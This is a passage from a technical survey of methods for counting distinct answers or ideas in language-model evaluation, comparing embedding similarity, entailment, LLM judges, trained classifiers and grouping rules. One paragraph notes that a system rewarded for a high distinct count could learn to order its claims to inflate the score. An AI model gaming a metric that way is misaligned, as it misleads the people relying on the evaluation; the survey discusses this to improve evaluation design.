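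A simplified model illustrates the effect of length. Suppose that a text's vector is the sum of its sentences' vectors, and that different sentences have orthogonal vectors of length 1. If two texts of ten sentences share eight, their cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. Two research proposals could reach this by describing the same problem and experiments, even if their remaining two sentences described different methods. But adding one unrelated sentence to a one-sentence claim lowers its similarity to the original to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the two no longer match at a threshold of 0.8. Real encoders don't just add up sentences, but they also have to fit the whole text into one vector.

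Text that every item repeats has the same effect as the shared sentences. Abdaljalil and colleagues attach the question to each answer before encoding it, as Kuhn and colleagues did for entailment. This should raise the similarity of all the answers. They tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95, and 0.95 worked best for detecting false answers. However, they labelled an answer correct if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95 under all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Because the labels also depend on embeddings, the result isn't independent evidence that 0.95 separates meanings well.

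Typical similarity varies by subject even when the encoder stays the same. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares hypotheses that models wrote after reading scientific papers. Hypotheses about different papers had a mean similarity of 0.39 when the papers came from AI4Mat, a workshop on AI for materials science, and 0.30 when they came from *PLOS Biology*. Similarity also varies between prompts. In Schaeffer and colleagues' labelled sample, the median similarity of different ideas exceeded 0.7 for 8 of the 15 prompts, so a single threshold would be too low for some prompts and higher than necessary for others.

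An evaluator could instead set the threshold from the data. When Yang and colleagues group the components of ideas, they set the cut-off to accept the closest 5% of pairs. This adapts to the encoder and the subject, but it treats 5% of pairs as matches however many are equivalent. Applied to whole items, it would accept about 10 of the 190 pairs in a list of 20, even if all 20 items were different. It would still accept only about 10 if the list contained nine distinct claims and 11 wordings of a tenth, which make 55 equivalent pairs.

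Some measures don't need a threshold. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas. Repeats lower this average, but it is not a count, and 20 unrelated ideas would score no higher than 10 unrelated ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists* also uses the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of distinct items. It divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by the number of items and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Two items with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and count as 1.38 items. Two different ideas with a similarity of 0.7 would count as only 1.53, so similarity that comes from a shared topic still lowers the count.

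### What the test saves

Embedding n items takes n encodings, while entailment takes two model runs for each of up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The difference is modest for 20 items, but 4,000 ideas take 4,000 encodings, compared with almost 16 million entailment runs. Embeddings still require about 8 million cosine similarities, but each takes only a few hundred multiplications. Adding an item later takes one more encoding.

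Kuhn and colleagues narrow the gap in computation by comparing each new item with only one member of each existing group. With no more than 200 groups, 4,000 ideas would need at most 800,000 comparisons, or 1.6 million model runs at two per comparison. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that, with 200 answers per question, their method was 60 times faster than their own version of Kuhn and colleagues' procedure.

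An evaluator can keep much of this saving without using cosine similarity to make the final decision. *HindSight* uses an index to find the 20 papers closest to each idea. Applying the same step within a list of 4,000 ideas would leave at most 80,000 pairs, about 1% of the total, for a more careful test. That test would miss true duplicates outside an idea's 20 nearest neighbours, and there could be many of these if the model had restated one idea hundreds of times.

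## Asking a language model or trained classifier whether two items are the same

For pairs that need a more careful comparison, an evaluator can ask a language model whether the two items are equivalent. Like an NLI model, the language model receives both items together, but the evaluator can write any standard of sameness into the prompt instead of relying on entailment. Two evaluators who both used a language model as a judge may therefore have counted different things, because their prompts set different standards.

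### Pairs, whole lists and trained classifiers

The simplest method is to ask a yes-or-no question about one pair of items. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) group a model's possible answers this way before deciding whether the model should commit to one. They include the question and two answers in the prompt and ask, "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?"

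A single prompt can instead group the whole list. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, number the responses to a question and ask a language model to return a group number for each in JSON. Their prompt includes an example with three responses about the capital of France. The first is a guess that it is Paris, the second is a definite statement that it is Paris, and the third is Berlin, so the correct output is 0, 0, 1.

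A model can also sort a whole list in one call by giving each item a group number. For 20 items, this replaces up to 190 pairwise calls, and the result can't break transitivity because each item gets exactly one number. However, the model may lose track of a long list or return too few numbers. Its verdict on two items may also depend on the rest of the list. For example, it may group two chicken soup recipes together when the other items are desserts, but separate them when the others are also chicken soups. If a group looks wrong, the evaluator has no pairwise verdicts to check.

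A single wrong number from the judge can have a large effect. Yeh and colleagues estimate a model's confidence as the share of its responses in the largest group. If that group holds six of ten responses, the estimate is 60%. If the judge wrongly merges a group of two into it, the estimate rises to 80%.

The last form is a small classifier trained on pairs that people have labelled. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a newer version of DeBERTa, the model used in Kuhn and colleagues' entailment test. The classifier takes little compute to run, and it learns what counts as the same from the labels, so nobody has to define that fully in words. But changing the definition requires new labels, whereas an evaluator can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

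### How the instruction sets the standard

In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) look for vision-language models whose answers about an image differ from those of other models. They pool the answers and ask a judge whether each of two responses "logically entails" the other. The test is looser than strict bidirectional entailment because the prompt also tells the judge to "ignore differences in wording or detail level" and to compare only the core claims.

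That addition changes the standard, because a judge that disregards detail should merge "1998" with "1 October 1998", which the strict test keeps separate. Liao and colleagues still call their method bidirectional entailment, so a reader can't tell what a paper counted from the name of its test alone.

Yeh and colleagues also define equivalence as bidirectional entailment, but they tell the judge to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital" matches "Paris is the capital". This suits their purpose because they measure hedging separately. In fact-checking, the same instruction would merge "The drug may cause liver damage" with "The drug causes liver damage", although a source could support only the first.

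Manchingal and colleagues ask whether two responses give the same answer to the question, which is a looser standard than strict entailment. In their worked example, a model reads a passage about Diwali and is asked what families make for it. The reference answer is "special holiday meals". The judges merged it with "special food", and most teachers marking a comprehension exercise would accept either answer. Strict entailment would probably keep the two separate, because special food need not be a holiday meal.

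*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard closer to added value. Its prompt asks whether the second response would give a reader "substantially new or different information compared to the first".

One pair from their paper shows how much the choice of instruction matters. A user shopping for a leather wallet asks for one store to try first, without the reasoning. Two of the four sampled responses recommend Bellroy. One praises its slim designs and three-year warranty, and the other praises its photos, prices and range of styles. The table gives the verdict a careful reader would probably reach under each instruction.

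| Prompt | Standard | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchingal and colleagues | same answer to the question | same | both name Bellroy |
| Liao and colleagues | core claims cover each other, whatever the detail | same | the reasons are details |
| Yeh and colleagues | same core meaning, ignoring hedging | unclear | the recommendation matches, but neither full response entails the other |
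| Li and colleagues | no significant new information | different | the second adds new reasons |

The other two responses recommend Fossil and Coach, so there are three distinct responses if the Bellroy pair is merged and four if it isn't. Li and colleagues regard the pair as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. That seems to conflict with the request, because a user who asked not to hear the reasoning would gain little from a second set of reasons. A judge applying the added-value standard could therefore merge the pair or keep it separate, depending on whether the judge considers readers in general or this user.

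For mathematics, Li and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for judging whether two solutions use different strategies. An algebraic and a geometric solution count as different even if they reach the same number, so an evaluator counting distinct answers would need another prompt. "Yes" means "different" in the mathematics prompt but "the same" in their general prompt, so code written to read the output of one would reverse every answer from the other.

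### Functional equivalence in NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues call their added-value standard *functional equivalence*. In one example, they asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Its suggestions included "Silver Mist" once, "Silvermist" twice, with slightly different explanations, and "Luna Cascade". A user who has seen one of the first three gains almost nothing from the other two, but "Luna Cascade" is a new name.

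They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses from a range of models, using some prompts of their own and others from real ChatGPT conversations. They trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the remaining 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + mistakes), where TP is the number of positive pairs the classifier correctly identifies.

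An appendix to the same paper gives the accuracy as 71.0%, also on 100 pairs and with the same F1 of 0.811. The higher figure, 79%, is probably right because it is consistent with that F1. With 21 mistakes, 45 correctly identified positives give an F1 of 90/111, or 0.811. With 29 mistakes, no whole number of correctly identified positives gives 0.811, since 62 gives 0.810 and 63 gives 0.813. The 79% may be slightly optimistic, because the appendix mentions adjusting the classifier's cut-off, possibly on the same 100 pairs.

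Zhang and colleagues count a model's distinct responses by sorting its ten responses into groups, one at a time. The classifier compares each response with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. They add the response to the first group whose member matches it, or start a new group if none does.

A classifier that is 79% accurate on pairs could distort this count a great deal. If its 21 mistakes divide about evenly between false matches and missed ones, it gets roughly a fifth of each kind of pair wrong. If every comparison independently had a 20% chance of error, ten entirely different responses would form about 5.5 groups on average, and ten versions of one response would form about 2.0. The average count would then range from roughly 2.0 to 5.5 instead of from 1 to 10, which would understate the differences between varied and repetitive models.

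The distortion is smaller than this for at least some models. In the published scores, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, averaged 6.74 groups and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, both outside the range that independent 20% errors would allow. The labelled pairs may have been harder than typical pairs in the benchmark, or the mistakes may be concentrated on certain prompts. The ranking of models with very different scores is probably right, but small differences are less reliable.

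The benchmark's second score, utility, also depends on the classifier. Each response gets a quality rating from 1 to 10, but a repeat counts as zero. Later responses count for less, on the assumption that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another response each time. With ten responses, the weight of response i is 0.2 × 0.8^(i−1) / (1 − 0.8^10), or about 0.18 for the second and 0.03 for the tenth. Wrongly treating the second response as a repeat lowers utility by up to 1.8 points out of 10, while the same mistake on the tenth lowers it by at most 0.3.

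### Testing classifiers against prompted models

The original classifier could read only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words across both responses, so it could miss a difference late in a long story. Li and colleagues needed to compare longer texts, so they trained ModernBERT-base on the same 1,000 pairs, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They used this new classifier to reward a language model for varied answers during training, which makes the classifier's mistakes more consequential.

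On the 100 held-out pairs, the new classifier agreed with people 78% of the time and the original classifier 79%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, did worse with the added-value prompt described above.

With 100 pairs, the standard error of a 79% accuracy is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. The one-point gap between the classifiers is well within sampling error. The result for the prompted models comes from only one prompt and two older models. Newer models could do better, and so could the same models if the prompt included some of the labelled pairs as examples.

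The DeBERTa classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 1,000 of the annotators' decisions, while the prompted models were given only a short description of the standard, worded differently from the annotators' own definition. This probably doesn't fully explain its better results, because Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the labelled pairs, and DeBERTa still separated equivalent pairs from different ones better than either.

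Li and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 89% on 200 examples, for a classifier that compares mathematical solutions. However, the labels came from another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the 89% measures how often the classifier matches that model's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

Liao and colleagues compared their judges with three human annotators on 200 pairs of responses. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the annotators' majority label on 88.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 90.5% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 91.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo is older and weaker than GPT-4o, which scored below 78% on NoveltyBench's pairs. The difference in scores probably has more to do with the difficulty of the pairs and the standard of sameness than with the quality of the judges. Deciding whether two responses make the same core claim is easier than deciding whether a user would benefit from seeing both.

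These figures need some caution. Accuracies of 88.2% and 91.8% aren't possible on 200 pairs unless some were left out, because each pair counts for 0.5%. The checklist at the end of the preprint also describes a different project, a method for erasing visual concepts.

Liao and colleagues also reran their audit with each judge. The number of suspicious cases barely changed, at 138, 142 and 145, but any two judges agreed on only 75% to 82% of the cases that at least one of them flagged. At 75%, the two judges share about 120 cases, and each flags roughly 20 that the other doesn't. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two judges agree about individual items.

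### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If people disagree about whether two items are the same, even a perfect judge can't match everyone's labels. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's own mistakes, a perfect judge would score 90%. A judge with a true accuracy of *a* would score 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), so a measured 79% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 86%.

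Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on their pairs, so we don't know the highest accuracy to expect on NoveltyBench. They credit one author, Susan Holm, with annotating the data for the classifier. If most of the labels reflect one person's judgment, a classifier trained on them can learn her habits on borderline cases, such as whether a new explanation makes a suggestion different. A prompted model can't learn these habits, so it might be marked wrong for judgments that another careful person would share.

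The three annotators' agreement on the pairs in *VISTA* had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half the pairs were equivalent, any two annotators agreed on roughly 90% of them all. The judges' reported agreement with the annotators' majority label is about as high, so this test could barely distinguish a better judge from these.

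A majority vote works well for careless labelling but not for disagreement about the standard. If two annotators think the reasons for choosing Bellroy matter and the third doesn't, the vote hides a question that the evaluator should have settled in the instructions.

### Order effects and inconsistent calls

A model's verdict on whether two items are equivalent can depend on which comes first, even though it shouldn't. Sometimes the prompt causes this. Li and colleagues ask whether the second response adds to the first, so the answer for "1998" and "1 October 1998" depends on their order. The evaluator has to decide how to treat such pairs.

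Requiring a yes in both orders, as Liao and colleagues do, makes the test symmetric but also stricter. If a judge recognises an equivalent pair 90% of the time in each order, and its errors are independent, it will say yes twice only 81% of the time. A 10% false-match rate would fall to 1%. In practice the errors in the two orders are correlated, so both rates fall less.

The same call can also give different verdicts when the model samples its reply at random. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6, two calls agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). At 0.95 they agree about 90% of the time, so the inconsistency mostly affects borderline pairs. Taking the majority of three calls doesn't help much with those, because at 0.6 the majority is "yes" only 65% of the time. Rerunning the evaluation could therefore still change the count of distinct items.

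### Using the probability of "yes"

An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid this randomness by reading the probability of "yes" directly. Manchingal and colleagues calculate

e = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the first token of the reply, adding together different spellings such as "yes" and "Yes". They count a pair as equivalent if e is at least ½. The division matters when the model might start its reply with another word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.60, although "yes" is well below one half on its own.

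The score ranks pairs from clearly different to clearly equivalent, and the evaluator can adjust the threshold, as with cosine similarity. The evaluator can also score the two items in both orders and either require both scores to reach the threshold or average them, as with entailment probabilities.

A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that people would call the items equivalent 70% of the time, so scores have to be checked against human labels. The method also fits poorly with prompts that ask for reasoning first, as Li and colleagues' prompt does. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model gives it, so the probability mostly reflects that one line of reasoning and can change if the model reasons again.

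Manchingal and colleagues take the score from five versions of the same model, each fine-tuned slightly differently, and merge two answers only if all five scores are at least ½. In the Diwali example, they compared "special food" with four other answers, and the lowest of the 20 scores was 0.776, well above the threshold. For harder pairs, if each version recognised an equivalent pair 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would recognise it only 59% of the time. The five share a base model, so their errors probably overlap. That would make missed merges less common than the 41% implied by independence, but it would also make it possible for all five to make the same false merge.

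## Turning pairwise verdicts into groups

A pairwise test compares two items at a time, so its verdicts on a whole list can conflict. For example, a test that ignores differences in level of detail matches the launch date "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but doesn't match those two with each other. Because these verdicts are not transitive, they don't determine how many groups there are.

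Errors can make the verdicts intransitive even when the underlying relation is transitive, as mutual entailment is. If a test recognises an equivalent pair 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 24% chance (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) of accepting exactly two of the three pairs among three equivalent items.

The verdicts can be drawn as a graph, where each item is a node and an edge joins any two items that pass the equivalence test. If the verdicts were transitive, any two items linked through other items would also be joined directly, and all the grouping rules below would give the same groups. The three answers instead form a chain, in which "1998" is joined to both of the others but they are not joined to each other.

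### Four rules applied to the three dates

The most inclusive rule puts two items in one group whenever a path of edges connects them, so the groups are the graph's *connected components*. All three answers end up in one group, although two of the dates contradict each other. Liao and colleagues use this rule in their audit of vision-language models. For each image and question, they pool ten responses from each of six models, test every pair and take the connected components.

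An evaluator can also go through the list in order and discard every item that matches any earlier item, including one already discarded. With the answers in the order given above, the evaluator discards "1998" because it matches the October date, then discards the March date because it matches "1998", leaving only the October date. Si and colleagues counted their research ideas this way.

*Leader clustering* compares each item only with the first member, or leader, of each group. The item joins a group whose leader it matches, or becomes the leader of a new group if it matches none. In the example, "1998" joins the October date's group. The March date is then compared only with the October date, which it doesn't match, so it starts a second group.

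Leader clustering, which compares each answer with one member per group, is common in work on semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues justify it on the grounds that equivalence is transitive. Min, Pham and colleagues give the same reason in *Propaganda AI* (2025), which audits models for unusually uniform opinions. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) also compares new answers with the first member of each group. It then uses the group sizes to allow for meanings that haven't appeared in the sample, so a grouping mistake affects the estimate of unseen meanings as well as the count of observed ones.

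The strictest rule requires every pair in a group to match. The two full dates can't share a group, so there are two groups, and "1998" can go in either. An evaluator can look for the smallest number of such groups or build them greedily, adding each item to a group only if it matches every member. The greedy method is easier but can produce more groups than necessary.

The table shows the counts for the three dates in different orders. It also includes a ring of five items, listed in ring order, each matching only its two neighbours. The column for the largest unmatched set gives the most items that can be chosen with no two matching. This method selects items rather than grouping them. Jiang and colleagues' CORE similarly selects unmatched claims before scoring a text.

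| List | Connected components | No match with any earlier item | Leader clustering | Largest unmatched set | Every pair matches (fewest groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, "1998" in the middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dates, "1998" first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dates, "1998" last | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring of five | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### Why the counts never change places

In every row, the counts stay the same or rise from left to right. This holds for any graph and any order of items, as long as all the rules use the same verdicts and the same order:

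1. **Connected components ≤ no match with any earlier item.** The first item listed from each component has no earlier match, because all its matches are in the same component. The discard rule therefore keeps at least one item per component.
2. **No match with any earlier item ≤ leader clustering.** An item that matches nothing earlier can't match an earlier leader, so it becomes a leader itself. Every item that the discard rule keeps is therefore also a leader.
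3. **Leader clustering ≤ largest unmatched set.** No two leaders match, since the later one would have joined an existing group instead of starting its own. The leaders are therefore an unmatched set, and can't outnumber the largest one.
4. **Largest unmatched set ≤ every pair matches.** Two unmatched items can't share a group under the strict rule, so each member of the largest unmatched set needs its own group.

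All five counts can differ on a single list made up of three dates with "1998" last, three dates about another event with the year first, and the ring of five. If nothing matches across these parts, their counts add up, and the totals for the 11 items are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, although the test's verdicts are the same each time.

The ordering also helps in comparing published counts. If Si and colleagues had compared each idea only with the ones they kept, which is leader clustering, their count of about 200 would have been the same or higher. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* counts connected components, which give the lowest of these counts. Its grouping rule therefore can't have inflated its finding that 98.8% of a human pool was unique, though a threshold that misses equivalent ideas could have.

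The rules can produce very different counts for a long list. In the earlier calculation with 4,000 different ideas and a 1 in 200 chance of a false match, the discard rule kept about 200. Leader clustering would keep about 610, because it compares each new idea with far fewer items. Connected components would almost certainly put all 4,000 in one group.

Manchingal and colleagues compared two methods on real answers to 500 questions. Their main method, which uses leader clustering and requires all five model versions to agree on a match, gave an average of 2.83 meanings per question. When they accepted a match from any one version and took connected components, the average fell to 1.32. The drop is in the expected direction, but they loosened the pairwise test and changed the grouping rule at the same time, so its size doesn't show the effect of grouping alone.

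Liao and colleagues tested a stricter grouping rule in place of connected components. The number of cases they flagged as suspicious fell only from 142 to 138, and the two rules shared 18 of their top 20 cases. They conclude that chains of matches mainly affect marginal cases. This is reasonable evidence for their audit, but it doesn't show that the number of groups barely changed. Their score rises when a model's own responses agree and when they differ from other models' responses. Splitting groups can lower the within-model agreement and raise the difference from other models, so the score could stay much the same even if the groups changed a lot.

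Zhang and colleagues' NoveltyBench uses a rule that doesn't fit the ordering. It compares each response with a randomly chosen member of each group. With "1998" in the middle of the list, the March date is equally likely to be compared with the October date or with "1998", so the same list in the same order can count as two answers or one. On the ring of five, this rule can give three groups, which is more than the number of items in the largest unmatched set.

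### How the order of the items changes the score

Connected components, the largest unmatched set and the smallest number of groups in which every pair matches don't depend on the order of the items, but the results of the discard rule, leader clustering and a greedy version of the strict rule do. In a chain of four items where each matches only its neighbours, greedy grouping in chain order gives two pairs. If the two middle items come first, they form a pair and leave each end on its own, which gives three groups.

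The count under the discard rule depends on the order of the items. It is highest when the largest set of items in which no two match is listed first, because none of them has an earlier match and the rule keeps them all. It is lowest when every item after the first in each component matches one already listed, because the rule then keeps only one item per component.

Leader clustering has the same maximum, and the same order achieves it. Its minimum is the size of the smallest set in which no two items match and every item outside the set matches at least one item in it. The leaders always form such a set, and listing the smallest one first makes its members the leaders.

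Suppose seven rewordings of one claim drift gradually, so that each matches only the one before and the one after. The correct count is one. The discard rule counts one item in the natural order, but four if the first, third, fifth and seventh come first, so a writer who wants a high score can gain three extra items by controlling the order. Leader clustering counts four in both of those orders and three if the second, fourth and sixth come first. It overcounts by at least two in any order.

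Order can also lower the score of an honest writer who opens with a summary. Suppose a system reports nine separate faults in a function and adds the general statement that the function mishandles its input. A test that accepts entailment in one direction would match the general statement with each fault, but wouldn't match the faults with each other. Both the discard rule and leader clustering would then count one item if the general statement comes first and nine if it comes last.

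A system doesn't need to know the merge rule to exploit this. If training rewards a high distinct count, the system could learn to put specific claims first and general ones last because reports written that way score better. The problem is smaller in semantic entropy, where the answers are usually independent samples. Nobody chooses their order, so the order adds noise but doesn't favour a particular writer.

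The evaluator can set the order instead of leaving it to the writer. Manchingal and colleagues process answers from most to least probable, averaging each answer's probability over the five versions of the model. The evaluator can also shuffle the list many times and average the counts. For the discard rule, this average can be calculated exactly. An item survives if it comes before everything it matches, so an item with d matches survives with probability 1/(d + 1), and the expected count is the sum of these probabilities over the list.

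In the example with nine faults, each specific fault has one match and the general statement has nine. The expected count under the discard rule is 9 × 1/2 + 1/10 = 4.6. Leader clustering averages 8.2, because it gives one group if the general statement comes first (a 1 in 10 chance) and nine otherwise. Shuffling stops the writer from choosing the result, but the discard rule still misses about half the faults on average. Listing specific items before general ones would give nine under both rules, if the evaluator could reliably tell them apart.

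### How many comparisons each rule needs

Every rule can require all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or 190 for a list of 20. This always happens when no two items match, because the evaluator has to rule out every pair. When some items match, the number of comparisons depends on the rule.

- **Connected components:** The evaluator can skip any pair already linked by a path. If all 20 items match, 19 comparisons are enough.
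- **No match with any earlier item:** The evaluator can stop checking an item as soon as it finds a match. Again, 19 comparisons are enough if everything matches.
- **Leader clustering:** With K groups at the end, it needs at most K(K − 1)/2 + (n − K)K comparisons. For 20 items in four groups, that is 70.
- **Every pair matches:** Putting all 20 items in one group requires all 190 comparisons, because the rule has to confirm every pair.

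After the comparisons are finished, it still takes a search to find the largest set in which no two items match, or the smallest number of groups in which every pair matches. No known method solves either problem efficiently for every large set of verdicts. Lists of 20 items are easy, but an evaluator with thousands may have to accept an approximate answer.

These differences rarely matter with embeddings but matter much more when a language model is the judge. Liao and colleagues' 60 pooled responses make 1,770 pairs, and each pair takes two calls, so testing every pair across 1,900 combinations of image and question takes about 6.7 million calls. *Propaganda AI* groups six responses from one model at a time, so each list has at most 15 pairs. Manchingal and colleagues explicitly assume transitivity within a group so that each question needs only a few dozen short model runs instead of a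 test of every pair.

In leader clustering, an item that matches two leaders can join the earlier group or, as in Manchingal and colleagues' method, the group with the stronger match. Both choices give the same distinct count, because the item doesn't become a leader. The choice still matters for measures that use group sizes, such as entropy, and for factual precision if the evaluator counts a group as supported when any of its members is.

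### Rules that allow for some wrong verdicts

Grouping items by connected components is especially vulnerable to a single false match. If ten items form two groups of five equivalent items, and the test gets every pair right except for one false match between the groups, that one error in 45 verdicts joins all ten items into one component.

*Correlation clustering* looks for the grouping with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is either a matched pair in different groups or an unmatched pair in the same group. Keeping the two groups of five apart creates one disagreement and merging them creates 24, so they stay apart despite the false match. For the three dates, a count of one and a count of two are tied. Putting all three in one group creates one disagreement, because the full dates were judged different, and putting "1998" with just one full date also creates one, because it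 matches the other too.

Finding the best grouping is again hard for large graphs. Leader clustering in a random order is a well-known approximation that averages at most three times the minimum number of disagreements. This is another reason for an evaluator to shuffle the list, although the guarantee doesn't extend to the count.

*DBSCAN*, a density-based method, is also meant to avoid joining groups through isolated links. An item is a core item if at least a set number of items, usually including itself, lie within a distance ε of it. Core items within ε of each other share a group, and other items within ε of a core item can join at the edge. DBSCAN labels the rest as noise. If the required number is one, every item is a core item and the groups are the connected components.

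A higher requirement makes chains less likely, but DBSCAN then labels an idea that appears only once as noise, because it has no close neighbours. Leaving noise out of the count would remove the most distinct ideas, so the evaluator has to count each noise item as its own group. McCabe and colleagues include DBSCAN on embeddings among the grouping methods they compare, with ε set to 0.075. If the distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, this corresponds to a similarity of 0.925.

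*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to judge pairs of texts and *spectral clustering* to remove the model's errors. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to find parts with many edges inside them and few between them. The standard version needs the number of groups in advance, which is awkward when that number is the score, but an evaluator can estimate it from the matrix's eigenvalues.

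Kaur and colleagues argue that comparing a new response with only one member of a group makes false merges too easy, so they average its match scores over all the members. In their example, a trivia question whose answer is the Bank of England, Kuhn and colleagues' method grouped the response "A nickname; what was it really?" with the correct answers. But the four responses before it were all "Bank of England" or "The Bank of England". Averaging over such similar members should give nearly the same score as using one of them, so the improvement in this example probably has another cause.

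Averaging can also merge a chain that leader clustering would split. If each match among the three dates scores 1 and each mismatch scores 0, then once "1998" has joined the October date, the March date averages 0.5 with that group. Kaur and colleagues start a new group only if the score for doing so, 0.5/(0.5 + number of existing groups), is higher than the response's best average. With one existing group, that score is 0.33, so the March date joins the group and all three answers count as one.

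The score for starting a new group falls to 0.09 with five existing groups and 0.05 with ten, so a response with a best average of 0.2 would start a new group early in the list but join an existing one later. Kaur and colleagues, who were measuring uncertainty about an answer, used 20 responses per question and found that changing the 0.5 in the formula to other values between 0.2 and 0.7 made little difference to their results. But in a count of ideas, the score for a new group would be only 0.005 after 100 groups, so an idea with almost any resemblance to an earlier group would join it and not add to the count.

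## How the methods compare with human labels and program execution

To check a merge rule, an evaluator needs an independent way to tell which items belong together. McCabe and colleagues had a person group short answers by meaning. When the items are computer programs, an evaluator can check more objectively by running two of them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

### Short answers grouped by hand

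McCabe and colleagues built POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions, each meant to have a set number of correct answers between 1 and 50. A person then removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer. The questions didn't always match the requested number. For example, one asks for a piece by Beethoven and has several hundred correct answers.

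GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the 13,100 answers into groups. With a single annotator, we can't tell how often a second person would have grouped them differently. Most of the grouping decisions are probably easy, but some take outside knowledge. For example, the wording doesn't show that "Moonlight Sonata" and "Piano Sonata No. 14" are the same piece by Beethoven.

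McCabe and colleagues compared the annotator's groups with those produced by bidirectional entailment and by embedding clustering. They used two models to label entailment. GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the answers, was given the question and two answers, while a small NLI model (a newer DeBERTa) was given only the answers. For clustering, they grouped embeddings from the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 using DBSCAN at four radii or HDBSCAN, a variant that looks for groups at several densities instead of using one fixed radius.

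### Three measures of agreement

The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* combines pairwise precision and recall by taking the square root of their product. If TP is the number of pairs that both the rule and the annotator put together, FP the number that only the rule put together and FN the number that only the annotator did, the index is

TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)).

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of answers that the rule and the annotator both group together or both keep apart.

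*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much information the rule's grouping of the answers gives about the annotator's grouping. It is usually calculated as 2I(R; A) / (H(R) + H(A)), where R is the rule's grouping, A is the annotator's, I is their mutual information and H is entropy. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when they are independent.

These measures, like pairwise precision and recall, don't give the error in the distinct count. The table shows how four possible results would score if the annotator put 100 answers into groups of 60 and 40.

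| Groups the rule produces | Distinct count | Fowlkes–Mallows | NMI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 (correct) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 100 together | 1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 30, 30 and 40 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 55, 40 and five single answers | 7 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The last rule scores better than the one above it on all three measures, although it counts seven groups instead of three. Five oddly worded answers affect only a small share of the 4,950 pairs, but each adds a group. An evaluator who wants an accurate count therefore can't choose a rule by its agreement scores alone.

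Stray groups distort the count even more when the evaluator extrapolates from a sample. McCabe and colleagues estimate how many meanings a model could produce in total, partly from the formula kn/(n − f), where n is the number of answers, k the number of groups and f the number of groups with a single member. For ten answers in two groups of five, the formula gives 2. If the rule wrongly splits one answer off each group, there are four groups, two with a single member, and the result rises to 4 × 10/8 = 5.

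### How the rules scored on POTATO

The next table gives the averages for questions where the annotator found at least two groups. For DBSCAN, it also shows the cosine similarity corresponding to each radius.

| Merge rule | Fowlkes–Mallows | NMI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 (similarity 0.95) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
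| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 (0.925) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 (0.90) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 (0.85) | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

With a radius of 0.05, embeddings nearly tie with the language model. Differences of one or two hundredths mean little with at most 131 questions and one annotator. The comparison also favors embeddings, because we can pick the best of four radii after seeing the labels. An evaluator with no labels would have to guess the radius. HDBSCAN doesn't need one, but it did worse than DBSCAN did with any radius up to 0.1.

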